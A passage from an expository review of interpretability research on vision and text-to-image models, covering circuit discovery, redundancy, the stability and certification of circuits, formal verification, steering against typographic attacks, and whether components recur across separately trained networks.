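The most direct evidence about redundancy in an ordinary vision transformer comes from Vi-CD ("Visual Circuit Discovery"), the one-by-one search that Żukowska and colleagues used to find their class circuits. The painted-out photographs keep the original background, so a connection that carries only "savannah" has nearly the same value in both runs, and the search drops it from the zebra circuit. To keep the search manageable, they treated the inputs to all the heads in a layer as one shared input, so a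 circuit can include one head's output and leave out another's, but it can't give the two heads different inputs. They also set the cutoff separately for each class, aiming for the smallest circuit that kept over 80% of performance, so a circuit's size depends partly on that target.

EAP-IG, the best of the faster gradient methods, needed about ten times as many connections as Vi-CD for similar accuracy, and plain EAP did little better than removing connections at random. Redundancy could explain part of this gap. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* argues that gradient methods miss every member of an OR arrangement, because none of them matters while the others are working, whereas a one-by-one search keeps at least one. The gap may also arise because the gradient estimates are inaccurate in vision transformers.

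Żukowska and colleagues tested how stable the circuits were by running the search 20 times for each class, with a different set of 128 photographs each time. Circuits for the same class had Jaccard similarities of 0.6 to 0.8, which means that two circuits of equal size would share 75% to 89% of their connections. Over a third of the connections (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of a class's runs. This figure presumably excludes connections that never appeared, since each circuit contains under a tenth of all connections.

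Related classes also shared more connections than unrelated ones. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgi overlapped more with the one for Cardigan corgi than with those for revolver or tench, and the revolver circuit was closest to those for rifle and assault rifle. The pattern also held among connections that appeared in every run, so chance inclusions can't account for it. A connection in the tabby circuit may well be in the circuits for other animals too, so it is hard to call it specific to tabbies.

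Żukowska and colleagues also searched for circuits that distinguish two particular classes, using photographs of both. Most connections in these circuits had already appeared in the circuits of both classes, and relatively few belonged to only one. They counted a connection as belonging to a class if it appeared in any of that class's runs, which makes sharing look more common than it would between two single circuits. Even so, the result suggests that a network may tell a cat from a dog mostly with parts it uses for both, rather than with parts dedicated to telling them apart.

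### Several working circuits or a noisy search

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the imperfect overlap to redundancy in the model and suggest that circuit discovery produces a "distribution over plausible circuits". A sceptic could say that this distribution is just noise from the search.

The redundancy reading has a plausible mechanism. If a one-by-one search tests A first in the toy network that uses the larger output, B still works, so replacing A changes nothing and the search discards A. Replacing B then destroys the answer, so the search keeps B. If the search had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Vi-CD patches only in the noising direction, which is the one that misses members of OR arrangements. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* reports that circuits found in GPT-2 small with 30 random seeds varied less when the search patched in both directions. We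 would expect this if missed OR members caused some of the variation.

But redundancy can't explain the variation by itself. If the search always visits A before B and the two are perfectly interchangeable, it will keep B every time, whichever photographs are used. Something about the sample must make it keep A instead. One sample might contain more cats seen from the side, for which only A works, or A's measured effect might be just above the cutoff by chance. Żukowska and colleagues write that small differences in the search can compound, because discarding one connection changes how much the next one matters.

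Two of their findings suggest that noise is part of the cause. Circuits became steadily more alike as the number of photographs rose from 8 to 128, so at least some of the disagreement among smaller samples came from having too few photographs. Connections from attention heads were the least stable, and most appeared in fewer than half of a class's runs. A ViT-B has 12 heads in each layer but only one MLP block, so a typical head probably contributes less than the MLP block and lies closer to the cutoff.

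The variable connections might also hardly matter, whether or not the search keeps them. The toy networks suggest a test that starts with two circuits for "tabby" and identifies the connections found only in the first and those found only in the second. Each set is removed from the full network separately, and then both are removed together. If the sets are real alternatives, removing either one alone will do little harm, but removing both will do a great deal. If the connections hardly matter, even removing both sets will do little. Żukowska and colleagues report no such test. Their results support a stable core for each class, but leave open whether the rest of each circuit is redundant or consists of connections that happened to pass the cutoff.

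### Steering with circuits and with random connections

Żukowska and colleagues also used their circuits to change behaviour, which tests whether the selected connections matter more than others. They added misleading words to photographs and searched OpenCLIP for circuits that carried 13 such words, using the photograph with text as the clean input and the original as the corrupted one. For each component in a circuit, they averaged the difference between its activations with and without the text to get a direction v. They then removed part of the component's activation h along that direction:

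new h = h − α · max(c, 0) · v, where c = (h · v) / (v · v)

The strength α controls how much they removed, and the maximum ensures that they changed only activations pointing towards the text direction.

| Added text | Attack success | Accuracy with added text | Accuracy on original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
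| Words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The steering strength α was set at the point where attack success had fallen by about 90%, so the accuracies are more informative than that drop. For the first two kinds of text, accuracy on the attacked photographs recovered most of the way, and ordinary accuracy fell by little more than a point. Steering an equal number of random connections reduced attack success much less. Strongly steering random connections outside the circuit, up to the middle layers, sometimes made the attacks more successful. The circuits clearly contain connections that matter for this behaviour.

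Steering only the early part of a circuit weakened the attacks considerably, but Hufe and colleagues stopped much the same kind of attack by removing heads in the second half of the network. The two results are compatible if information about the text has to pass through both places. Hufe and colleagues looked at what heads write into the class token, while the steering also changes the patches, which must hold information about the text before any head can move it. An experimenter could then stop the attack at either point, as in the toy network that uses the smaller output, and neither point would be the only location of the behaviour.

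A second experiment used RoCOCO, a benchmark that inserts words for dangerous things into captions and counts how often a model matches the altered captions to harmless pictures. The score was 11.7% before steering. Steering the circuits for three kinds of gun lowered it to between 4.9% and 5.7%, and steering random connections lowered it to between 8.8% and 9.2%, about 40% of the improvement from steering the gun circuits. Żukowska and colleagues attribute this to a general effect of ablation. Another possible explanation is that information about danger is spread so widely that steering almost any set of connections removes some of it.

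If behaviours had separate modules, adjusting two at once should not cause interference. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures, using features from a sparse autoencoder. Doubling one set of task-related features raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.0 points, while changing that set together with another lowered it by about 1.7 points. Zhou concludes that the sets interfere. But to keep the total change equally large, Zhou multiplied the combined set by 0.5, which weakens the features under the study's formula. Accuracy may have fallen because the model relies on those features, so the result is weak evidence against modules.

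### Weak heads in the encoder, strong heads in the decoder

A behaviour can also be spread over many components without any of them being spare. The best recent example is *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, from November 2026, which covers three models that answer questions about pictures. Each has a vision encoder, which is a vision transformer, followed by a language-model decoder that produces the answer. The researchers took pairs of pictures with the same two objects in swapped positions, asked the same question about both (for example, whether the dog is to the left or right of the table), and patched activations from one run into the other. They measured

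recovery = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

where each difference is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the opposite answer. A recovery of 1 means that the patch restored the clean answer's full lead.

Patching the encoder's entire output gave a recovery of 0.98 to 1.0. Patching a single encoder head gave at most 0.025 in Ministral and InternVL, and at most 0.05 in Gemma, except on front-or-behind questions, where Gemma was guessing. If the heads' effects added up, restoring the answer would take at least 40 heads at 0.025 each. The researchers suggest that the encoder spreads spatial information over many image positions and that the decoder later connects it to the words in the question.

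The contrast between patching the whole output and patching single heads is not very surprising. Before any head acts, the image patches showing the dog already contain its appearance, and their place in the grid already indicates where it is. Patching the whole output replaces this information, but patching one head does not. The experiment also only inserted clean values into corrupted runs, which misses heads that work only in combination. Weak single-head effects could therefore mean that many heads each contribute a little, that several heads are jointly required, or that the information mostly bypasses the heads. Removing groups of encoder heads from the clean run would help separate these explanations.

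In the decoder, single heads had large effects. One head in Gemma restored the answer completely, although the best heads in Ministral and InternVL reached only 0.32 and 0.26. Removing the top 1, 7 and 12 heads in Gemma, Ministral and InternVL respectively typically eliminated at least 90% of the behaviour. The remaining heads could not take over, which is evidence against redundancy for this task. Yet when only the top heads were kept, none of the behaviour remained, and recovering even half of it required at least 71% of the decoder's heads. From the removal test alone, an experimenter might have concluded that Ministral's circuit consisted of seven heads, but those seven could not answer the question on their own.

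Two differences in method may explain why Vi-CD found small sufficient circuits and the spatial study didn't. The spatial study ranked each head by what it could restore by itself, so a head that helps only in combination with others would rank low. Vi-CD instead judged each connection in the context of those still in place. The spatial study also replaced every excluded head's output with an average, which removes general processing such as reading the question. In Vi-CD, excluded connections kept their values from the painted-out photograph, so much of the network's ordinary processing of the scene continued outside the circuit.

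## Whether an effect holds on other images

The three views predict different results on new photographs. If components have stable functions, a head that carries evidence for cats should still do so, and a new search should find it again. If the original result was an accident of the sample, the head's effect should shrink and a new search should find a different component. If several components have overlapping functions, the head should keep its effect, but a new search may well find one of the others.

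### Keeping the component fixed, or repeating the search

A test that keeps the component fixed would patch Joseph's head, head 4, on perhaps 100 new pictures that show both a cat and a dog, and record how much the logit difference changes on each. A test that repeats the search would patch all 144 heads on those pictures and check whether head 4 again has the largest effect.

The two tests can disagree in either direction, as in this invented example. The numbers are average effects on the cat-minus-dog difference.

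| Head | Original photographs | New photographs, first case | New photographs, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The original search picks head A. In the first case, A works almost as well on the new photographs, but a new search picks B. In the second case, a new search picks A again, even though its effect has fallen by 80%. Reporting only that both searches found the same head would leave out this drop.

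Most studies of image models have run only one of the two tests. Hufe and colleagues kept the same heads and found that removing them also weakened attacks with handwritten notes. Maliha and Hougen repeated their search on new images, as did Żukowska and colleagues, but both teams took the new images from the same source as the old ones. The circuits that Żukowska and colleagues found for the same class overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8. Anani and colleagues ran both tests on shifted images, in work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

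### Searching again with photographs deleted

Their method, Certified Circuits, can be added to almost any existing search. In the main experiments, the search ranked the channels of ResNet-101, a convolutional network, by a gradient-based estimate of their relevance and kept the top fraction in each layer. It considered 3,840 channels, all at the outputs of the network's four main stages. Anani and colleagues picked 100 ImageNet classes at random and used 50 photographs of each. For each class, they did the following:

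1. Delete each photograph with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20 of the 50.
2. Run the search on the remaining photographs and record which channels it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, with new random deletions each time.
4. Put a channel in the circuit if its probability of selection is reliably above 0.95, and rule it out if that probability is reliably below 0.05. Otherwise, abstain.

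The last step allows for sampling error across all 3,840 channels at once, so in practice a channel enters the circuit only if the search selects it in at least about 98% of the runs. Out of 1,000 runs, a channel selected in 995 is included and one selected in 3 is excluded. If a channel is selected in 700, the method abstains, which also leaves the channel out. Repeating the search adds little time because the relevance scores for each photograph are computed only once. On a desktop graphics card, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1 second for a single ordinary search.

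### What the guarantee covers

The method comes with a guarantee about edits to the set of photographs, where an edit means adding, removing or replacing one of them. The number of edits it covers is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

where τ is the threshold for the vote and p is the probability of deleting a photograph. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this gives log(0.55) / log(0.6) ≈ 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit to a set of 50 photographs.

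Replacing one photograph can change the result in only 40% of runs, because in the other 60% the procedure deletes that photograph and the search gets the same input as before. If the search selected a channel in more than 95% of runs before the replacement, it must still select it in more than 55%, which is a majority. With two replacements, the procedure deletes both photographs in only 36% of runs, so the guaranteed share falls to 31% and the majority is no longer certain. In general, the channel keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula.

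This argument proves slightly less than Anani and colleagues state. They state that no single edit can change a decision to include or exclude a channel, but they prove only that each such decision would keep its majority. Suppose the search selects a channel in every run, and someone then swaps in a photograph that makes the search drop the channel whenever that photograph is present. The channel's share of runs falls from 100% to 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so the same procedure would now abstain and leave the channel out of the certified circuit.

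A higher deletion probability covers more edits but needs more photographs. With p = 0.99, the guarantee covers 59 edits, but each run keeps only half a photograph on average from a set of 50, and the resulting circuits were much less accurate. When the set had 1,000 photographs, each run kept about ten, and the certified circuits did better than ordinary ones on all five sets of test images.

Even 59 edits would change only 6% of a set of 1,000 photographs. Replacing photographs of crocodiles with cartoons of them changes the entire set, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Experiments are still needed to show whether a circuit works on shifted images.

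### Results on shifted images

Anani and colleagues tested their circuits on the original ImageNet photographs and on four shifted sets. OOD-CV shows familiar objects in unusual settings, poses and weather, and covers only six classes. They used pictures with mild out-of-focus blur from ImageNet-C. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other two sets. ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-O contains objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes in the original set.

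Each test measured accuracy on pictures of the circuit's own class, with every channel outside the circuit set to zero. An "ordinary" circuit is one found by a single search on all 50 photographs.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Channels kept, ordinary | Channels kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
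| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 42% |

The certified circuits were smaller and more accurate on every set. But the figures overstate how well both kinds of circuit perform, because each one is for the circuit size that did best on that test set. A user who had to choose one size in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The ImageNet row also uses the same photographs as the search.

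The results also depend heavily on how the search ranks channels. When Anani and colleagues ranked them by average activation, certified circuits scored only 36% on ImageNet-A, compared with 20% for ordinary circuits. With a third method, based on each channel's rank on individual pictures, certified circuits scored 28% and ordinary ones 24%. The 94% figure holds only for the relevance ranking.

Some of the improvement could have come from averaging over 1,000 runs. To test this, Anani and colleagues also built circuits from every channel that the search selected in more than half the runs. These circuits beat the ordinary ones but did much worse than the certified ones on all five sets, so the strict threshold matters too.

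Certification made much less difference in a vision transformer, a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches. The best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits were within about 2 points of each other on every set. The largest gains were again on ImageNet-A and OOD-CV, where the certified circuits were also considerably smaller. The test covered only the 9,216 output channels of the MLP blocks, not the attention heads, so it gives no direct evidence about a head like Joseph's.

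Anani and colleagues also repeated the search on each shifted set and compared each class's new circuit with its ImageNet circuit. Certified circuits generally had higher median overlap than ordinary ones, and the overlap varied less between classes. The improvement was largest on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A. This is good evidence that the method tends to find many of the same channels when the pictures change in style or setting.

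ImageNet-O was the exception, with overlap that varied widely between classes for both methods. Anani and colleagues attribute this to circuits reconfiguring for some classes. A simpler explanation is that ImageNet-O has no pictures of the original classes. ImageNet includes triceratops, for example, while ImageNet-O has pictures of Tyrannosaurus rex. There is little reason to expect a search on Tyrannosaurus rex pictures to find the same circuit as a search on triceratops pictures.

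### How a circuit can score 94% when the network scores 7%

A third of the network's channels were much more accurate than the whole network, whose low score reflects how Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A. They collected photographs of 200 classes from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, then deleted every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly or gave more than a 15% probability of belonging to the right class. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained, and they chose 80 of these by hand. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50 and tends to make similar mistakes, so its score was almost certain to be near zero.

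The filter doesn't explain the circuits' high score, though. The certified circuits scored above the 90% or so that Hendrycks and colleagues estimate their graduate students would get on ImageNet-A. Anani and colleagues suggest that certification removes channels that respond to misleading cues. In the circuit for "digital watch", the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the channels on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists. Removing such channels could well help with photographs whose background misleads the network.

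Another possible explanation is that the circuit favours its own class on every picture. The test uses only pictures of that class, so a tabby circuit that labelled everything "tabby" would score 100%. A circuit could come close to this by keeping most of the evidence for "tabby" and losing most of the evidence for other classes. The invented circuit below keeps 80% of the tabby score and 20% of the lynx score.

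| Photograph (invented) | Full network, tabby / lynx | Answer | Circuit, tabby / lynx | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tabby in an odd pose | 6 / 8 | lynx | 4.8 / 1.6 | tabby |
| A lynx | 4 / 12 | lynx | 3.2 / 2.4 | tabby |

The circuit corrects the network's mistake on the first photograph and introduces a new one on the second. A test on tabbies alone would reveal only the correction.

Several of the results fit this explanation. Accuracy rose to a peak as Anani and colleagues added channels, then fell towards the full network's level. They attribute the fall to "competing or spurious features". But competing features include those the network needs to recognise other classes, such as lynx, in pictures that aren't of a tabby. The advantage of the relevance ranking also fits. Researchers usually compute gradient-based relevance from the score for the target class, so this ranking would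 tend to pick channels that raise that score, while a ranking by activation has no such tendency.

The ImageNet-O result is even harder to interpret as better recognition. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to one of the 1,000 classes. None of the pictures belongs to any of those classes, so no circuit could give a correct answer. Anani and colleagues don't state which label they counted as right, but the full network's score of 81% suggests that it was the ResNet-50's mistaken one. In that case, the certified circuits, which scored 98%, repeated the mistake more often than the full network did.

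The circuits may still distinguish their own class from others, since the images of watch faces and dials suggest that at least some of the channels respond to the right objects. A simple test would be to run each circuit on pictures of other classes and count how often it answers with its own class. Anani and colleagues don't report this test, so the 94% on ImageNet-A shows that the circuits are good at answering "tabby" for tabbies, but not that they can tell tabbies from anything else.

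Two other studies at least partly avoid this weakness. Bau and colleagues tested their twenty ski-resort units on ski resorts and other places together, so a network that always answered "ski resort" would have scored 50%. Żukowska and colleagues also scored their class circuits on the target class, but they then merged the circuits for two classes and report that the merged circuit could tell the two apart without further training. This is hard to explain if each circuit merely favours its own class, because the merged circuit would then have no way to tell the classes apart. However, the experiment used only ten classes, including golf ball, church and French horn, which are much easier to distinguish than a tabby and a lynx.

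### A guarantee for small changes to the pixels

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a different kind of guarantee. Instead of changing which photographs the search uses, they consider every picture that differs slightly from a few given ones. The circuit must satisfy

|s(circuit, z) − s(full network, z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of a given picture

where s is the score for the correct class and δ is the largest difference allowed. "Within ε" means that no pixel value differs by more than ε. Even a tiny ε allows infinitely many pictures, so testing a sample of them can't establish the claim.

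To prove it, Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input. They then use a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a network's output over a range of inputs. Starting from the full network, they remove each component in turn and restore it unless the verifier can prove that the two scores stay within δ. The ordinary version of the search checks this only on the given pictures.

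| Images | Components in the network | Ordinary circuit | Share of ordinary circuits within δ throughout | Verified circuit | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

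All the verified circuits were guaranteed to stay within δ because the search rejected any removal that would have exceeded it. The more informative result is that many ordinary circuits failed on pictures that a person could hardly tell from the originals. The verified circuits also needed only one to three more components on average, which is encouraging.

The method is far from working on a vision transformer. The largest of these networks has 72 components to consider, compared with 9,216 channels in the ViT-B test. An ordinary search took less than a second on all four networks, while verification took minutes even for a network with eight components. Hadad and colleagues expect the method to scale as verifiers improve.

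The range of pictures is also narrow. Each circuit had to work only near three pictures, all of the same class where there were classes. When Hadad and colleagues made ε five times larger for the handwritten digits, the verified circuits grew from 15.8 of the 31 neurons to 28.8. Photographing the same cat from another angle changes many pixels by far more than even the larger ε. The guarantee rules out circuits that fail after an imperceptible change to the three pictures, but it gives little reason to expect a circuit to work on a different photograph.

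These experiments also show that circuits can be much smaller when they are tested only on the score for the correct class. The main test does this, so the scores for the other nine digits can change freely. In a further experiment, Hadad and colleagues required all ten scores to stay close to the full network's, but allowed each one to differ by 4 instead of 2. Even with this looser limit, the ordinary circuits grew from 12.6 neurons to 25.6 and the verified ones from 15.8 to 28.1, or from about half the network to nearly all of it.

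A third approach uses statistical estimates instead of proof over a range of pictures. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) calculates confidence intervals for how well a causal claim about a network holds under a stated distribution of interventions. Some of these intervals remain valid no matter when the experimenter stops collecting data. In tests on handwritten digits and on GPT-2 small's circuits for indirect objects, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. Asiaee also makes explicit that the results depend on the chosen distribution. For example, an interval from photographs of cats facing the camera would not apply to cats seen from the side.

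### A search can be stable and wrong

Overlap between the circuits found on different images can't by itself establish that a circuit is correct. A search that ignored the images and always returned the first 100 channels would find the same circuit every time, without giving any information about how the network works. Real searches are better than this.

Overlap is even less informative when the photographs stay the same. Anani and colleagues ran the whole certification procedure 40 times for each class with different random deletions, and the circuits overlapped by 0.973 on average. This shows that 1,000 runs are enough to give a stable vote, but not that the circuit would hold on other photographs, because every repetition used the same 50. The ordinary ranking has no random step, so it would score a perfect 1 on this test.

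A cue that nearly all the photographs share is a more realistic danger. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and snow with shovels. If 45 of 50 shovel photographs show snow, a random selection of 20 will contain about 18 with snow. A channel that responds to snow could then get nearly every vote and enter the certified circuit for "shovel". The method left out the wrist channels for "digital watch" because the votes on them were split, but if every photograph had shown a wrist, the votes might well have been unanimous. Deleting photographs at random can't reveal this kind of error. Testing the circuit on photographs of shovels in a garden shed could reveal it, and so could repeating the search on such photographs.

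The method can also leave out components that matter. Suppose heads A and B each carry enough evidence for "tabby", and a search that removes components one at a time keeps A in half the runs and B in the other half. Neither head comes close to 95%, so the method abstains on both and the certified circuit contains neither, although the network needs at least one of them. This is less likely with the relevance ranking, which scores each channel separately, but could easily happen with the search that Żukowska and colleagues used.

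When several circuits work equally well, as in the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues trained, a stable search may return the same one every time. A toy network from Hadad and colleagues shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and six components. It combines the components' outputs with XOR, so the network outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One component outputs b, two output a, two output "a XOR b", and one always outputs 0. The two copies of a cancel out, as do the two copies of "a XOR b", so the network always outputs b.

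The component that outputs b is a perfect circuit by itself. Another perfect circuit, which shares no components with the first, combines one copy of a with one copy of "a XOR b" and also always gives b. A search that prefers the smallest circuit will always return the first. A search restricted to pairs of components could just as consistently return the second.

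## Whether an effect holds in other models

A circuit can work on cartoons, blurred photographs and odd viewpoints and still be specific to one trained network. Even if Joseph's attention head (layer 11, head 4) carried evidence for cats in every picture tested, that would not show whether a different vision transformer has a similar head. The layer and head numbers would not help locate one either.

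### Why a head's number means nothing elsewhere

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary because an attention stage adds up their outputs. If we swapped all the weights of heads 4 and 9, the network would give the same answers, but the evidence for cats would now come from head 9. Each layer has 12 heads, so even if a retrained copy had an exact counterpart of Joseph's head in the same layer, there would be only a one in twelve chance that it was head 4.

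The 64 numbers that Joseph patched have no fixed meaning either. The matrix W_V produces them and W_O reads them, and for any invertible matrix M,

(W_O · M⁻¹) · (M · W_V) = W_O · W_V

so two heads can do exactly the same thing with completely different numbers in between. An experimenter therefore can't copy a head's activation from one network into another.

A retrained copy of a network may also recognise cats as well as the original but distribute the computation differently across its heads. Suppose one head moves the cat-minus-dog difference by 3 in the original, while three heads move it by 1 each in the copy. On a photograph where "cat" leads by 2, patching the one head flips the original's answer, but patching any single head in the copy does not.

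Fine-tuned networks are an exception. A network trained a little further from another's finished weights usually keeps its heads in the same positions, so head numbers still match between the two. For the same reason, finding an effect in both is only weak evidence that it holds in networks trained separately.

### Ways to match components

Because component numbers don't correspond across models, researchers have to match components by some property. They can compare activations on the same pictures or the patches that two heads attend to. If the two networks share an output space, such as ImageNet class scores, researchers can compare the heads' outputs. They can also compare how removing each component harms performance.

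These methods can choose different counterparts. In the invented example below, head P belongs to one network and the other three heads to another.

| Head | Attends to | Writes to the class token | Change in cat − dog when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | the cat's face | evidence for "cat" | −2.0 |
| Q | the cat's face | where the face is in the picture | 0 |
| R | the cat's whole body | evidence for "cat" | −0.3 |
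| S | the cat's paws | evidence against "dog" | −2.0 |

Q is the best match for P when components are compared by attention, R when they are compared by what they write, and S when they are compared by causal effect. Causal effect is closest to what a localisation claim is about, but it can mislead when a network has redundant components. R may do the same job as P and have a small effect only because its network has a backup for it.

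A weaker claim does not require each component to have a counterpart in other models. The claim might be that a type of role recurs, such as heads that carry written text, or that the role appears in roughly the same part of the network. Hufe and colleagues' results on written text support this kind of claim, because they identified the heads separately in each of five model sizes.

### Units and dimensions that recur

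The universality hypothesis, usually credited to Olah and colleagues (2020), holds that separately trained networks learn the same or similar features and circuits when their tasks are similar. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), who describe it this way in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, add that nobody has settled how strong the similarity is.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) was an early test on image models, covering eight networks, including ResNets, vision transformers and image generators. The method takes 1,600 pictures from a generator and correlates the activation maps of every unit in the generator with those of every unit in a classifier or other recognition network. It keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches. It typically found about 50 shared concepts, including colours, contours, noses and ears.

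The researchers also used the matches to control a generator. They took the activations from a photograph of a dog and adjusted the input of a cat generator until its matched units responded similarly. The generator then produced a cat in the dog's pose. This suggests that different networks share units for noses and ears, and that these units respond to both cats and dogs. But the experiment changes the generator's input, so it doesn't show what removing a matched unit from each network would do.

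Larger models contain more of these matched neurons, but as a smaller share of the total. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared MLP neurons in image generators with those in three families of recognition models, which ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They used a stricter rule, under which each neuron had to be the other's single closest match. The number of matches followed

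matches = c · (number of neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, a network with 15 times as many neurons has about 5 times as many matches, so the matched share falls to about a third of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so the result isn't simply a product of having more neurons to choose from. For most neurons in a large model, then, we shouldn't expect to find a counterpart by this method. Dravid and colleagues note that attention heads or directions spread over many neurons may carry shared computations that their method can't detect.

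In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models without matching neurons. They measured how similarly each model's second-to-last layer represented every two photographs in a set of 22,248 object photographs. They then broke each model's similarities down into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight. One dimension might give high weights to animals and another to red things. They matched dimensions one to one between every two models and scored each dimension by its average agreement with its matches, after correcting for chance.

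The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, whereas repeated analyses of a single model typically reach 0.84. Dimensions with high scores mostly grouped objects by meaning. Human raters failed to make sense of only 4% of these dimensions, compared with 78% of those with the lowest scores. Differences in architecture, training data, training objective and size did not explain which dimensions recurred.

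A dimension can matter in its own model even if few other models share it. Mahner and colleagues measured how much each dimension contributed to its model's similarity structure and found almost no correlation with how widely it was shared (0.01). The head Joseph studied could therefore be important in its own network even if it had no counterpart in other networks. The study also describes networks' final representations, and networks could arrive at the same "animal" dimension through quite different circuits.

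### Retrained copies

A cleaner test keeps the architecture and data the same and changes only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Bali and colleagues did this with language models, training 50 copies of each design with 2 to 8 layers and 5 copies of each 12-layer design. For every attention head in one copy, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each other copy, then averaged these similarities.

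In an 8-layer model, the average score was close to 1.0 in layer 1 but fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. Early and late layers were generally more stable than middle ones. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores only slightly, and most heads still matched best with heads at a similar depth. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to be the more influential ones, which makes it harder to find an important head again in another model.

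The high scores in early and late layers are harder to interpret because heads there also resembled the other heads in their own layer, which made a good match easier to find. A score of 1.0 may mean that a copy has the same head, or that it has several heads with much the same attention pattern. Attention patterns also don't show what a head writes, as heads P and Q illustrate.

Trott tracked when and where heads that attend to the previous word appeared during training in the Pythia language models. Across copies trained from different seeds, these heads appeared at very similar times, but the layers they appeared in varied considerably.

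A direct test of causal effects gave a worse result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) estimates the effects of ten components in one small language transformer, aligns a second copy to it as closely as possible, and compares the estimates with the effects of ablating the matching components in the second copy. The estimates did not transfer. Within a single copy they were almost perfect (correlation above 0.999), but the method guarantees that mathematically. The failure could mean that the copies work differently, or that the alignment paired the wrong components.

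Almost no evidence of this kind exists for image models. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the same intervention on copies of a vision transformer trained from different seeds. The closest is still a 2018 study in which Zhou, Sun and colleagues found regularities across five copies of AlexNet but did not match individual channels between them.

*Interpretability in Action* (2024), which removes single heads from an agent that plays Minecraft from images of the screen, compares its study of one model to a biology lab "with a single rat". It warns that a copy retrained from another seed could behave differently in the same situation. Training dozens of large vision models is expensive, but ViT-B is small by current standards, and even five copies trained from different seeds would be informative.

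### Causal tracing in text-to-image models

One localisation result held in some text-to-image models and failed in others. These models turn a caption into a picture in two stages. A text encoder converts the caption into vectors, then a second network starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those vectors. In the models discussed first, the second network is a UNet, which takes in the caption vectors through its cross-attention layers.

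In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing, a form of denoising, to Stable Diffusion. They added random noise to the vectors for the important words in a caption, such as "Van Gogh". They then restored one layer at a time to its clean value and used CLIP to score how well the resulting picture matched the caption. Their test captions included 168 about objects in different places, 560 about artistic styles and 560 about colours.

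In the text encoder, restoring only the first self-attention layer, at the last word of the relevant phrase, was enough to restore the picture. This held for objects, styles, colours and actions. In the UNet, many layers could restore the picture, and they differed from one attribute to another. The researchers then tried to remove styles and objects by editing the text encoder's weights. This worked in the first self-attention layer but not in the later ones, which is good evidence that the finding is real for this model.

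A year later, in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) tried the same tracing on other models. They found the single place again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in the newer SD-XL or DeepFloyd. In the UNets, only about 5% of SD-XL's layers had a causal effect, and none of DeepFloyd's had a strong one.

Basu and colleagues concluded that the single place appears only when a model uses a CLIP text encoder by itself. SD-XL combines two encoders, and DeepFloyd uses a different kind, called T5. The test may have missed equally concentrated knowledge in SD-XL, because restoring a layer in one encoder could still leave the other passing on a corrupted caption. This wouldn't explain the DeepFloyd result, since that model has only one encoder.

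They then introduced LocoGen, which works in the opposite direction. It gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a caption without the attribute (for example, "a house in the style of painting" instead of "in the style of Van Gogh") and tests whether the attribute disappears from the picture. The table shows where the controlling layers begin.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
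| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
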